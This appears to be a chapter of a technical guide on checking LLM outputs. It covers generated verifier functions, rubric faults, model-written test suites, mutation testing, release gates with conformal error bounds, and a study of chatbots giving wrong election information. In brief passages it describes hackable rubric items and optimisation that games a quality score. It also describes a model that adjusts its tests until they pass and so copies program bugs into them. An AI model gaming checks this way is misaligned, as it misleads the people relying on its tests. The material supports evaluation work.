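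Developers may not know in advance which checks will separate good answers from bad ones. *AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) presents a method that searches for these checks, using answers already labeled, for example, as "correct" or "incorrect". A model reads some of the labeled answers and writes several small sets of Python functions, where each function checks one property. An answer usually has to pass every function in a set.

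The method then improves the sets over 20 rounds. In each round, it picks the set with the highest value of

F1 + αE − βN + γB.

F1 measures how well the set's verdicts match the labels. N is the number of functions, so larger sets lose points. B is 1 if the set correctly identifies more than half of the good answers and more than half of the bad ones, and 0 otherwise. E is larger for sets that the search has rarely tried to improve, which stops the search from always returning to the same set. The weights α, β and γ are chosen separately for each task.

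A model then diagnoses what went wrong in up to ten false acceptances and up to ten false rejections by the chosen set. In a second call, it writes up to three revised sets, for instance by replacing a weak function. The final sets contained one to six functions.

The table shows the model that did best on each benchmark. GPT-4.1 wrote the answers used in the search. The last column shows the results of applying the same functions to answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

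| Benchmark | Labelled answers | Model writing the checks | F1 before search | F1 after search | F1 on the other model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (mathematics) | 60 | GPT-5.4 | 38.8 | 80.1 | 74.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 182 | GPT-5.4 | 47.4 | 79.6 | 78.7 |
| ComplexFuncBench (tool use) | 240 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.6 | 96.4 | 74.3 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 300 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.4 | 81.5 | 79.5 |

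The models' starting F1 scores were very low. The scores appear to be averages of the F1 for correct answers and the F1 for incorrect ones, so a function that rejected every AIME answer would score 38.8. Three of the five models started at exactly 38.8, so their first checks probably did no better than rejecting everything. Much of the gain therefore comes from replacing useless checks.

The scores after search are also optimistic, because Pezeshkpour and Hruschka calculated them on the same answers that guided the search. The last column, which uses another model's answers, is a better guide, although it still covers the same benchmarks. Other models' results in that column were uneven. On tool use, GPT-5.4's functions scored 85.1 on the original answers but 49.7 on the other model's, no better than before the search.

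One of the functions for tool use checks whether the agent successfully called a tool that matches the user's request. If the user wants a taxi, for example, a taxi search must have succeeded. Another function rejects answers that directly follow a tool error, since the agent may be inventing a result. Both functions check a record of the agent's actions, so they can detect a missing search even when the final message sounds confident. But the first function identifies taxi requests by looking for "taxi", "cab" or "ride" anywhere in the text, so a mention of "cabin luggage" would also trigger the taxi requirement.

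AutoPyVerifier can also give different verdicts on the same output, because a model extracts fields such as the final answer before the Python functions run, and its extractions can vary. The best set of functions for AIME compares the final answer with a field called "reference_answer". The extraction prompt has no separate place for an official solution, so the model may have to solve the problem itself to fill in this field.

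Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also let GPT-4.1 run the functions on its drafts before answering. Its accuracy rose from 34.7 to 51.7 percent on following instructions, but only from 61.7 to 63.3 percent on tool use. GPT-4.1 can probably use feedback such as "the answer has too many words" more easily than being told that a long series of tool calls went wrong.

### What code can check in a refund reply

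Code works well for testing properties that have an exact definition and appear in a predictable form. For example, it can count words or bullet points, find a required booking number, check that a date exists, or confirm that the amounts in a table add up. Code cannot reliably test whether a reply is polite, whether a customer will understand the explanation, or whether two sentences contradict each other.

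Many requirements fall in between because they concern an exact fact that a reply can word in many ways. Code can calculate the correct refund from the ticket prices, the fee and the time of cancellation, but it is harder to write code that determines what the reply promises. For example, searching for "voucher" would catch an unauthorised offer, but it would also reject a reply that correctly explains why the airline doesn't offer vouchers.

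The airline can have a model extract the promised refund, the fee per ticket and the deadline from the draft, then use code to compare them with the policy. The model can still misread the draft, but it no longer has to calculate the refund or interpret the policy. Alternatively, the system can produce these values as separate fields, which code can check before a template inserts them into the reply.

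Code can also check facts that no judge could find in the reply. If the draft says that both tickets are cancelled, a function can look up the booking to verify this.

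## What is wrong with generated tests, and how can they be checked before use?

Models make mistakes when they write tests. On RubricBench, judges chose the right answer far less often with generated criteria than with human-written ones, and even after UTGen's training, about two thirds of a model's tests for subtle bugs were useless. A developer therefore has to check the tests before using them, either by looking for known kinds of fault or by trying them on answers whose quality is already known.

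### Nine faults in a checklist

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) sorts the faults of rubrics into nine kinds, called the RubrIc Failure Taxonomy (RIFT). The taxonomy is based on 85 rubrics, some written by people and some by models. In the first of four rounds, three experts criticised rubrics in their own words, and GPT-5.2 proposed categories for the criticisms. The experts then revised the categories until further rubrics revealed no new faults.

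The table applies the nine faults to the airline's reply about the 140-euro refund.

| Fault | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | A word of praise has no agreed meaning | "The reply is clear and professional." |
| Ungrounded verification | The judge has nothing to check a fact against | "The refund is correct", with no amount or policy supplied |
| Non-atomic criterion | One item bundles several requirements | "The reply gives the refund, explains the fee and confirms the cancellation." |
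| Missing criterion | No item covers something the request needs | No item asks whether the reply confirms the cancellation |
| Rigid criterion | The item is stricter than the task | "The first sentence is 'Your refund is 140 euros.'" |
| Redundant criteria | Two items score the same thing | "The refund is 140 euros" and "The customer gets 140 euros back" |
| Hackable criterion | Padding earns the points | "The reply mentions the refund policy at least four times." |
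| Misaligned criterion | The item has the wrong goal or a false assumption | "The reply persuades the customer to rebook." |
| Miscalibrated weights | Minor items outweigh essential ones | 5 points for a greeting and 1 for the right amount |

Aich and colleagues class subjective, ungrounded and non-atomic items as problems of reliability, and the other six faults as problems of validity.

Some faults look alike but need different fixes. The checklist item "The refund is correct" needs the expected amount, 140 euros, rather than a definition of "correct". Two items are not redundant just because one depends on the other. For example, code must compile to pass its tests, but code that compiles may still fail them.

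### Finding a fault from the rubric alone

Aich and colleagues wanted to detect these faults before anyone uses a rubric, so they computed 17 signals from its text. For one of them, GPT-5.5 plays five experts, each of whom says whether a criterion is essential to the task. If n of N experts say yes, the criterion's content validity ratio is

(n − N/2) / (N/2).

The ratio is (4 − 2.5) / 2.5, or 0.6, with four votes out of five, and −0.2 with two. Other signals measure how closely the criteria relate to the core of the task, how well they cover its objectives, and how much they repeat each other.

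To test whether the signals identify particular faults, the researchers deliberately damaged 60 rubrics written by human experts, half for professional work and half for command-line tasks. For each of eight faults (all but miscalibrated weights), they made a copy of every rubric with that fault in half of its criteria, which gave 480 damaged rubrics. They made another 240 from 15 of the original rubrics by damaging a quarter or three quarters of the criteria.

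A simple statistical classifier was then used to identify the fault in each half-damaged rubric from how its 17 signals differed from the original's. The classifier was correct 75.0 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing. Claude Opus 4.8, given the task and the rubric and asked to name the fault directly, was correct 56.7 percent of the time.

This comparison favours the signals. The classifier used the differences between a damaged rubric and a clean one, but Claude never saw the clean one and had to consider that there might be no fault. An airline with a newly generated checklist would also have no clean version to compare it with, and wouldn't know whether it had a fault. To use the signals, the airline would first need to know their typical values in sound checklists. Each damaged rubric also had only one kind of fault, while real rubrics can have several.

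Claude's errors suggest that simply asking a model what is wrong with a checklist is unreliable. Claude labelled only 18 percent of the undamaged rubrics as sound, and it missed the fault in all 60 rubrics with ungrounded items. It identified every misaligned rubric, but two thirds of the rubrics it labelled misaligned had a different fault or none.

A single quality score can also mislead. When the researchers merged pairs of criteria, the rubrics' average relevance score rose, because a merged criterion touches on more of the task. A system that generated rubrics to maximise this score would tend to produce merged criteria.

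### Weights that hide a serious failure

Reading the criteria does not reveal bad weights. When Aich and colleagues moved weight from essential criteria to inessential ones, 16 of the 17 signals did not respond. They therefore compared the weights in the 60 original rubrics with the votes of the simulated experts. For 12 rubrics, no comparison was possible because the experts rated all criteria the same. In 10 of the other 48, criteria with more weight tended to be the ones the experts considered less essential.

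The panel was GPT-5.5 playing five roles, and human experts had chosen the weights. The ten disagreements are therefore between people and a model, and the people may have been right in some of them. Those ten would still be a good place for a reviewer to start.

Another measure, failure score retention, is the largest share of the score that an answer can keep after it fails one essential criterion and meets all the others. If an essential criterion has weight w and all the weights add up to W, failing it leaves a score of

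1 − w/W,

and failure score retention is the highest such value among the essential criteria. If a rubric has penalties, W includes their size too.

Suppose the refund rubric gives weights of 5, 3, 1 and 1 to the amount, the fee, the deadline and a greeting, so W is 10, and the panel considers the first three essential. A reply that fails only the amount scores 1 − 5/10, or 0.5. One that fails only the fee scores 0.7, and one that fails only the deadline scores 0.9. Failure score retention is the highest of these, 0.9, so a reply could give a customer the wrong deadline and still score 90 percent. If the panel considered only the amount and the fee essential, failure score retention would be 0.7. If the weights were reversed, a reply that promised the wrong refund amount could score 90 percent.

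The human rubrics averaged 0.95, which may reflect their length rather than careless weighting. The value rises with the number of criteria, and a rubric with 20 essential criteria of equal weight also has a value of 0.95. For a long checklist, making the amount compulsory is more effective than continuing to adjust its weight.

### An audit of medical rubrics

*Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, September 2026) applied an earlier version of RIFT, which had eight kinds of fault, to rubrics for medical conversations. Its main source was HealthBench Professional, which has 1,135 criteria written by physicians. GPT-5.4 flagged 65.4 percent of these criteria as misaligned or rigid and 29.6 percent as non-atomic.

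These rates depend heavily on the judge. Across five judges, the share of non-atomic criteria ranged from 11.4 to 29.6 percent. The judges also agreed poorly on which criteria were faulty, although the same models agreed closely on whether an answer met a criterion. By majority vote, 55.9 percent of the criteria were misaligned or rigid and 11.3 percent were non-atomic. No clinician checked these judgments. Since Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly flagged so many rubrics as misaligned, false alarms may account for part of these high rates.

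The audit has better evidence on how bundled items affect scores. Dixit and Hosseini split each bundled criterion into separate ones, divided its points equally among them, and had the same judge grade the same answers again. Suppose a 6-point criterion requires at least one of three contact options. A reply with one option gets all 6 points before the split and 2 after. If the criterion requires all three, a reply with two options gets 0 points before the split and 4 after.

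The scores moved as expected from this arithmetic. Splitting lowered scores by 8.2 to 15.9 points in conversations with "at least one" criteria, depending on which models wrote and graded the answers, and raised them by 18.9 points in conversations with "all of" criteria. A change in the judge's overall strictness would have moved both sets of scores in the same direction. In a comparison of six models graded by the same judge, splitting every bundle lowered scores by 0.6 to 2.9 points and did not change the ranking.

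On a set of mental health conversations, splitting the "at least one" criteria mostly raised scores. More than half of these criteria were penalties, so an answer with one of several listed faults lost fewer points than before.

Splitting an item is not always an improvement. A customer may need only one of the three ways to reach the airline, but if the item were split, a reply would lose marks for leaving out the other two. Bundled items did not change which model came first, but where answers must reach a pass mark, a difference of 16 points could decide whether one passes.

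### Suites that reject correct programs

A test suite or answer key has to accept every correct answer, including ones its author never thought of. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared how well models judge a single answer with how well the same models write a suite or key that sorts all answers correctly.

In the simplest experiment, the models saw 15 words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". They either judged one word at a time or listed all the words that fit. The researchers scored both with F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model accepts most of the right words and few wrong ones. Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters scored 0.60 when judging and 0.26 when listing, and the version with 72 billion parameters scored 0.77 and 0.48. The prompt contained all the information the models needed for either task.

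Chen and colleagues collected 1,560 correct and 904 incorrect programs for the problems in HumanEval+. Four Qwen2.5 models judged individual programs with an F1 of 0.74 to 0.90. When the same models wrote a test suite for each problem from its description, the suites accepted only 19 to 42 percent of the correct programs, although they rejected 94 to 98 percent of the incorrect ones. The high rejection rate for incorrect programs is weaker evidence of good tests than it seems, because a suite that rejects nearly every program will also reject nearly every incorrect one.

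Most of the bad suites ran without crashing. Of 164 suites by the 14-billion-parameter model that were examined more closely, 70 percent ran but contained an assertion that the official solution failed, and only 9 percent crashed. The model had predicted the wrong output or invented a requirement, such as an error message for an input that the description never mentions. A suite for the airline's refund program might likewise require an error whenever a customer cancels one of two tickets, and if the policy allows this, every correct program would fail the suite.

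Better prompts helped, but even with the best of four wordings, the test suites accepted only half of the correct solutions. Larger commercial models had the same problem. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.1's suites accepted 36 percent of the correct solutions and Claude Opus 4.8's accepted 44 percent.

### Errors that a reviewer misses

A second person or model could review a generated answer key, but reviewers notice some errors much more easily than others. Chen and colleagues took 240 lists of synonyms from WordNet, a database of English words, and either added two wrong words to a list or removed two correct ones. Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters caught 71 and 86 percent of the added words, respectively, but restored only 10 and 15 percent of the removed ones.

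Reviewers can spot a wrong entry in a list more easily than a missing one, because they have to think of the missing one themselves. Suppose the airline's list of acceptable ways to state a 140-euro refund contains "140 euros", "EUR 140" and "190 euros". Most reviewers would strike out the last one. Fewer would notice that "one hundred and forty euros" is missing, and a review that only removes entries would leave the test rejecting replies that use it.

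The 72-billion-parameter model restored 37.5 percent of the missing words, but largely because it suggested so many. On lists with nothing missing, it proposed 5.5 additions on average, while the smaller models proposed about one. GPT-5.1 had a similar problem even in the 15-word task, where it could see every candidate and check it against the rule. It caught omissions 64 percent of the time, but it also proposed additions to 54 percent of the keys that were already complete, a difference that could be due to chance. For words wrongly added to the key, the corresponding figures were 94 and 64 percent, a clear difference.

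Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in a system that produced 43,227 school exercises. Among fill-in questions that failed because of their answer keys, an automatic evaluator marked 316 keys as missing a valid answer and 33 as including a wrong one. When rerun, the evaluator repeated only a quarter of its "fail" verdicts on such questions, so the ratio is a rough indication at best.

The review results apply to lists, so they also apply to checklists that are missing an important item. They apply less directly to test suites, because a wrong expected output is written down and a reviewer can find it by working through the example.

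### What reasoning repaired

All the models in these comparisons answered in one attempt, without reasoning first. When GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 could reason, the gap between listing and judging words in the 15-word task nearly disappeared. GPT-5.1's F1 for listing rose from 0.67 to 0.98, about as high as its score for judging. A model that reasons can go through the words and apply the rule to each one.

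Reasoning improved test suites less consistently. On 80 programming problems, it raised the share of correct solutions that Claude's suites accepted from 49 to 79 percent. For GPT-5.1, the share fell from 39 to 32 percent, which may be due to chance. Programming problems often don't give a short rule that the model can apply case by case, so it has to work out the intended behaviour from prose and examples.

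When a rule exists, it is better to ask a model for the rule than for a list. Even the 3-billion-parameter model scored 0.999 when it wrote a small Python function to pick out the words. Similarly, the airline should have a model write the refund calculation from the policy instead of a table of correct refunds. But the prompt in the experiment stated the rule, and a model that has to infer the airline's rule from old emails has a harder task.

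Chen and colleagues had each model produce ten lists, combine them, and judge every entry, but the resulting list was no better overall than one from a single attempt. Even combined, the ten lists missed nearly half or more of the right answers, and the models judged their own borderline suggestions poorly.

### Training on a flawed answer key

A faulty answer key does more damage when it supplies the reward in training. Chen and colleagues trained a small model to name a word with a given meaning and rewarded it for words in an answer key. One version used WordNet's synonym lists as keys, and the other used keys that Qwen2.5-14B had written in one attempt. The generated keys contained only 51 percent of WordNet's synonyms and also included some wrong words.

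Before training, 57 percent of the model's answers were in WordNet. This rose to 91 percent after training with WordNet's lists and to 73 percent after training with the generated keys, a difference of 18.5 points. Some of that difference is an artefact, because WordNet leaves out genuine synonyms and the model trained with WordNet's lists was graded using the same lists.

The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with questions that have exact answers, such as naming a number between 20 and 80 that is divisible by 3 or 5. The generated keys were much better here and contained 93 percent of the correct numbers. Accuracy rose from 88.8 percent to 97.2 percent with perfect keys and 95.3 percent with generated ones. Perfect keys led to higher accuracy in all six pairs of training runs, by 1.9 points on average. Training on imperfect keys helped in both experiments, but someone who looked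 only at the rewards would not have known that better keys would have helped more.

### Known-correct probes

A *known-correct probe* is an answer known to be right that a developer uses to check whether a test wrongly rejects it. Chen and colleagues ran each generated suite on its problem's official solution and discarded the suites that rejected it. Without this check, the suites generated by the four Qwen2.5 models rejected 58 to 81 percent of correct solutions. The suites that passed the check rejected 1 to 5 percent.

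The drawback is that most suites fail. Only 20 to 39 percent of the Qwen2.5 suites passed, so a developer would need several attempts at many problems. Passing also does not prove that a suite is good, because a suite that accepts every solution will pass. A quarter of the few passing suites from Mistral-7B, a weaker model, accepted every solution. A developer should therefore also test each suite on some answers known to be wrong.

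A single probe may be too similar to the answers the test author had in mind. In the first experiment, Qwen models wrote the solutions. When the researchers used correct solutions from other model families, the rejection rate for Qwen2.5-14B's surviving suites rose from 1.0 to 6.4 percent. The airline should test its checklist on several good replies in different styles, perhaps one brief, one formal and one that writes the amount in words. If a correct reply fails the item that requires an apology, the item is faulty.

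Probes are easiest to get for tests that people reuse. They are harder to get for a prompt-specific test, since each probe has to answer the same request. If the airline already had a reply about these two tickets that it knew was right, it could send that reply and wouldn't need to generate and test another.

### Correcting the expected outputs

Discarding a whole suite also throws away its good inputs. Chen and colleagues kept the inputs, ran the official solution on them, and replaced each wrong expected output with what the solution returned. This raised the share of Qwen2.5-14B's suites that were usable from 21 to 69 percent. The resulting suites rejected 3.6 percent of other correct solutions and caught 94.6 percent of incorrect ones. The model's inputs were good, but its expected outputs were often wrong.

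Weaker models gained the most. Mistral-7B ended up with 10.6 times as many usable suites, and none of them accepted everything. Substituting values could not fix the suites that still failed, because they contained invented requirements, such as an error that the function was supposed to raise. The corrected suites also rejected between 7.5 and 16.1 percent of correct programs from other model families, so some tests still relied on details of one solution.

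The method requires a program that is already correct, so it makes sense when the airline is replacing an old refund program it trusts. But any mistake in the old program would end up in the corrected tests.

### Seeding faults

Probes reveal tests that are too strict. To find tests that are too lenient, developers can put small faults into a correct program and see whether any test fails, a method called mutation testing. In the refund program, they could ignore the number of tickets when deducting the fee, or change the 24-hour limit to exclude a cancellation at exactly 24 hours. The mutation score is the share of these faults that the tests catch. The airline can check a checklist the same way, by taking a good reply, changing 140 euros to 190 or the 24-hour deadline to 12 hours, and confirming that the right item fails.

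*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) used seeded faults to compare tests written by a program's builder with tests written afresh. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small services, such as one for booking rooms, and wrote tests for them. In a new conversation, the same model wrote a second set without seeing the first, working from the specification alone and then with the code. Over five runs of each service, the builder's tests caught 85.1 percent of the 46 seeded faults and the second set caught 95.4 percent. The builder had handled some subtle cases correctly in the code but did not test them. When GPT-5.5 wrote the second set, its tests also caught 85.1 percent, so starting afresh mattered more than using a different company's model. However, the study compared only one pair of models.

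Mutation scores and coverage may be unreliable as general measures of test quality. Coverage is the share of a program's statements or branches that the tests run. In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) checked both measures against real bugs. They had 11 models write over 100,000 tests for 318 Java methods, each with a buggy and a corrected version. A suite detected the bug if at least one test passed on the corrected version and failed on the buggy one.

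When the models wrote tests from the corrected code, those with higher average branch coverage and mutation scores also detected more bugs, with a correlation of 0.86 for each measure. These correlations rest on only 13 data points, some of which are the same model with and without reasoning. Among suites by the same model, the correlations were weak, so a developer could use the scores to choose a model but not to decide which of its suites to trust. The number of tests was not a good guide either.

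When the models wrote tests from the faulty code, coverage no longer predicted which models would detect the bugs. A test can run every line of the refund program and still expect 190 euros. Mutation testing does not apply here, because it starts with tests that pass on the current program, and a test that exposes an existing bug fails on that program.

### Why Claude's tests compared well with human ones

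*The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored* (Leith, 2026) reports a much more favourable result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had spent several weeks writing a program called Extractor for Leith, along with 1,423 tests, most of which it wrote without being asked. Leith compared a sample of these with tests from Django and Pandas, two large projects where people wrote most of the tests.

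For the first row of the table, Leith undid the program change that came with each test and checked whether the test then failed. The second row is the share of seeded faults that individual tests caught in the code changed alongside them. For the last two rows, AI agents looked for flaws in the tests' design, and a person confirmed the critical ones.

| Measure | Extractor (Claude) | Django (people) | Pandas (people) |
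|---|---|---|---|
| Tests that failed when the change was undone, % | 96.6 | 97.7 | 95.4 |
| Seeded faults caught, % | 53.2 | 48.0 | 45.0 |
| Tests with a critical flaw, % | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Tests with a moderate flaw, % | 19.4 | 12.9 | 14.8 |

Claude's tests caught faults about as well as the human-written tests, though more of them had moderate flaws. In one critical case, a test was supposed to show that an exact match takes priority over a partial match. Its data contained only one image, which both rules would find, so the test still passed after Leith removed the rule for exact matches.

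The first row makes the tests in all three projects look somewhat better than they are. If a change added a new function, undoing it removes the function, and any test of it will fail. The second row has no natural pass mark, since even the tests of mature projects caught only about half of the seeded faults. Low scores were still useful for finding tests to inspect. Leith found real defects in 5 of the 42 Extractor tests that scored lowest on either of two versions of this measure, and none in the tests that scored highest.

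Newer models explain some of the difference from earlier, more negative studies. In Quay, another project with tests written by Claude, 10.3 percent of the tests by Opus 4.5 and earlier versions had a critical flaw, compared with 3.7 percent of those by later versions. But model age cannot explain why Leith disagrees with Chen and colleagues. Claude Opus 4.8 is newer than the model that wrote Extractor, yet when it wrote test suites in one attempt without reasoning, they still rejected more than half of the correct programs.

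The models worked under very different conditions in the two studies. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, they wrote tests from a description and could not run them. Claude developed Extractor's tests together with the program and could run them and fix any that failed. Leith also scored only tests that the current program passed, which leaves out the fault Chen and colleagues found most often, a test that rejects correct code. Both studies examined whether tests catch faulty programs, and their results on this broadly agree.

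Another difference is that Leith scored individual tests, while Chen and colleagues scored whole suites, and one wrong test is enough to make a suite reject a correct program. If 0.7 percent of tests are wrong and the errors are independent, about half of 100-test suites will contain at least one wrong test.

In Sion and April's experiment, only 0.7 percent of the tests that Claude wrote in a new conversation were wrong, yet the full set rejected a correct program in 14 of 15 runs. Most of these rejections happened because the researchers' own software ran some tests incorrectly. After they fixed it, the tests still rejected a correct program in 8 runs. When they also removed the tests that failed on a reference program, two rejections remained. In both, tests required a service to accept passwords with unusual characters, but the specification didn't say whether it should.

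Tests like Extractor's would help the airline notice if a later change broke a refund program that already works. They are weaker evidence that a new program follows the policy, because a model that adjusts its tests until they pass may copy the program's mistakes into them.

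## How can test results decide what gets released?

A release gate does one of four things with a draft. For the airline's refund replies, they could work like this:

- **Release:** the draft passes its tests, and the system sends it to the customer.
- **Redraft:** the draft leaves out the fee, so the system returns it to the model with the failed item.
- **Withhold:** the system sends only a fixed message with a link to the refund policy.
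- **Send to a person:** an employee receives the draft and the failed tests, and writes to the customer.

A system abstains when it either withholds a draft or sends it to a person. Redrafting takes little effort, but it only helps if the model has the facts it needs. For example, if the booking record doesn't include the cancellation time, the model can't supply it in a new draft, but an employee can ask the customer.

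The airline also has to decide how likely an error must be before an employee reviews the draft. Suppose a wrong reply costs the airline 60 euros on average, and a review costs 3 euros and catches every error. Sending a draft without review costs 60p euros on average, where p is the probability that the draft is wrong, so a review is worthwhile when p is above 3/60, or 5 percent.

### What a gate lets through

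Suppose the model drafts 1,000 replies and 200 of them are bad. The gate passes 10 percent of the bad drafts and 90 percent of the good ones. The table counts each draft once, because repeated attempts would change the odds.

| | Bad drafts | Good drafts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 20 | 720 | 740 |
| Blocked | 180 | 80 | 260 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Of the 740 released replies, 20 are bad, or 2.7 percent, compared with 20 percent without the gate. But the gate also blocks 80 good drafts, so an employee who reviews all the blocked drafts will find nothing wrong with 31 percent of them.

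The gate's false acceptance rate of 10 percent is the share of bad drafts that pass, while the 2.7 percent is the share of released replies that are bad. The second figure depends on the base error rate. If b is the base error rate, F the share of bad drafts that pass and G the share of good drafts that pass, the error rate among released replies is

bF / (bF + (1 − b)G).

The next table applies the same gate to 1,000 drafts at four base error rates.

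| Base error rate | Released | Released replies that are bad | Blocked | Blocked drafts that are good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 892 | 0.1% | 108 | 92% |
| 5% | 860 | 0.6% | 140 | 68% |
| 20% | 740 | 2.7% | 260 | 31% |
| 50% | 500 | 10% | 500 | 10% |

An error rate measured on one kind of request therefore doesn't carry over to another, even if the gate works equally well on both. The gate also becomes harder to justify as the drafting model improves. At a base error rate of 1 percent, it blocks 99 good drafts for every 9 bad ones it catches.

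At a base error rate of 20 percent, halving the false acceptance rate would lower the share of bad released replies from 2.7 to 1.4 percent. Halving the false rejection rate would lower that share only to 2.6 percent, but would let 40 more good drafts through.

### Choosing a threshold

The airline has a score for each draft, such as the weighted share of checklist items passed, and must choose the lowest score at which it will release a draft without knowing the error rates beforehand. If it picks a threshold that worked well on past replies, that success might have been partly luck.

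Conformal risk control is a family of methods for choosing the threshold from labelled examples. It puts a ceiling on the error rate among released answers, and the ceiling holds with a stated probability. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, tested it on tasks with checkable answers, such as extracting names from text and answering factual questions. The procedure has four steps:

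1. People label a sample of the system's answers as right or wrong.
2. The system scores each answer.
3. Starting with the strictest threshold, the developer calculates the error rate among the labelled answers that would be released, and adds a margin for bad luck.
4. If the total is no higher than the target, the developer moves to the next lower threshold. At the first failure, the developer stops and uses the last threshold that passed.

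Kotte used 200 evenly spaced thresholds and skipped any that would release fewer than 20 labelled answers.

The fixed order matters because, with 200 thresholds to choose from, there are many chances for a bad one to look good by luck. The procedure can end at a threshold that is too lenient only if the strictest threshold whose true error rate is above the target passes the test. If the margin keeps the chance of that at or below 10 percent, the chance that the procedure ends at a threshold that is too lenient is also at most 10 percent.

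The proof holds for any score, including one based on a checklist, as long as the developer chooses the scoring method before using the labelled answers. If the airline rewrites a checklist item because the item gave the wrong result on some of those answers, the airline needs a new set of labelled answers.

If a score is poor at separating right answers from wrong ones, the ceiling still holds, but the gate has to block more good answers. Kotte compared how well six scores made this separation, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. On seven of the eight datasets, the best score measured how often the model's answers agreed when it was asked the same question repeatedly. It reached between 0.60 and 0.82 on those seven. Scores based on the probabilities the model gave to its own words reached only 0.49 to 0.62 on the same datasets, so they were of little use there. Kotte did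 not test checklist scores.

Thresholds are most useful when higher scores mean fewer errors. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, found that this holds less well as a judge chooses among more answers, partly because it has to spread its probability over more of them. They compared pairs of confidence thresholds and counted how often the stricter one led to less agreement with people. For Qwen2.5-72B choosing among summaries, this happened in 14 percent of pairs with 5 candidates and 34 percent with 20. They propose that the judge first narrow the candidates to a shortlist, then either choose from it or abstain. The problem affects an airline that generates 20 drafts and releases the one the judge scores highest, but not an airline that tests a single draft.

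### How many labelled answers are enough?

The margin in step 3 shrinks as the number of labelled answers grows. The simplest version uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent values between 0 and 1 is likely to be from its true value. If n labelled answers score above the threshold and a share r of them are wrong, Kotte's version of the ceiling is

r + √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)),

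where δ is the accepted chance that the true error rate is higher.

Suppose the airline has fixed a threshold, and 10 of the 500 labelled replies that score above it are wrong, an observed error rate of 2 percent. For 90 percent confidence, δ is 0.1 and the margin is √(2.996/1,000), or about 5.5 percentage points. The airline can therefore certify only that at most 7.5 percent of released replies are wrong.

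To certify an error rate of at most 5 percent at the same observed rate, the margin has to fall to 3 percentage points, so n must be 2.996 / (2 × 0.03²), or about 1,665. Only replies that the gate would release count toward n, so if it releases 74 percent of drafts, people have to label about 2,250 drafts. Even if none of the released replies were wrong, certifying 5 percent would take 600 released replies.

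Hoeffding's bound needs so many answers because it allows for the worst possible variation in errors. When errors are rare, other methods give tighter bounds from the same labels. The table shows what each method would certify from 10 errors in 500 replies, again with 90 percent confidence.

| Method | What it takes into account | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | Number of replies and observed error rate | 7.5% |
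| Empirical Bernstein | The same, plus how much the errors vary | 4.9% |
| Clopper–Pearson | Exact probabilities for right-or-wrong labels | 3.1% |

The airline could therefore certify 5 percent with the replies it already has. Clopper–Pearson requires each reply to be either right or wrong, while the other two methods also work for partly wrong replies.

The 90 percent means that if the airline repeated the whole procedure many times with new labelled samples, the true error rate would exceed the ceiling in at most one run in ten. It isn't the chance that a particular customer's reply is right.

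Kotte tried 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target error rate, with targets of 20 percent or less. Hoeffding's bound certified a threshold in 51 of them, and a more efficient method based on sequential betting did so in 80. In the main run, every certified threshold kept the error rate within its target on held-out answers from the same dataset. In nearly nine out of ten combinations, no threshold could be certified, mostly because the models made too many errors.

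### The least share a gate must withhold

If the base error rate is above the target, some withholding is unavoidable. Let μ be the base error rate, α the target and p the share of drafts the gate releases. The released drafts can contain errors worth at most αp of all drafts. The other 1 − p are withheld, and at most all of those are wrong. Together these must account for every error, so

μ ≤ αp + (1 − p).

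Rearranging gives the smallest share the gate can withhold:

1 − p ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α).

Of the airline's 1,000 drafts, 200 are bad. To get bad drafts down to 2 percent of those released, a perfect gate would have to withhold 0.18/0.98, or 18.4 percent, of all drafts. It would withhold 184 bad drafts and release 816, of which 16 would be bad. Withholding 180 isn't quite enough, because the 20 bad drafts left would be 2.4 percent of the 820 released.

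The gate in the first table withholds 26 percent of drafts and lowers the error rate among released drafts to 2.7 percent. Reaching that error rate requires withholding at least 17.8 percent of drafts. The gate withholds more than that because it blocks 80 good drafts by mistake.

For a given error target, a better drafting model can lower the minimum share of answers that a system must withhold, while a better gate can only bring the system closer to that minimum. On a set of names in news text, the average error was 42 percent for a 3-billion-parameter model and 24 percent for a 72-billion-parameter one. Kotte calculates that meeting a 10 percent target would require withholding at least 36 percent of the small model's answers and 16 percent of the large one's.

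### Chatbots and voting questions

The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots and AI search tools before the US elections of November 2026, using the wording of popular Google searches. Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9 percent of answers about voting logistics in an October sample were outdated or wrong on a stated fact.

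If the seven were one system, reducing the share of wrong answers from 13.9 percent to 2 percent would require withholding at least (0.139 − 0.02)/0.98, or about 12 percent, of answers. A gate with the airline's error rates would reduce it to 1.8 percent but withhold 21 percent of answers, about two fifths of them correct.

The share of answers a chatbot would need to withhold varies widely. ChatGPT was wrong or outdated in one answer in ten, so it would need to withhold at least 8 percent. Claude was wrong or outdated in one in three, so it would need to withhold at least 32 percent. Anthropic told NPR in November that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit reported comparable results on the web interface.

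The minimum also depends heavily on what counts as a bad answer. Only 5.9 percent of the answers could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline or skipping a required step. If only those answers count as bad, the minimum for a 2 percent target falls from 12 to 4 percent.

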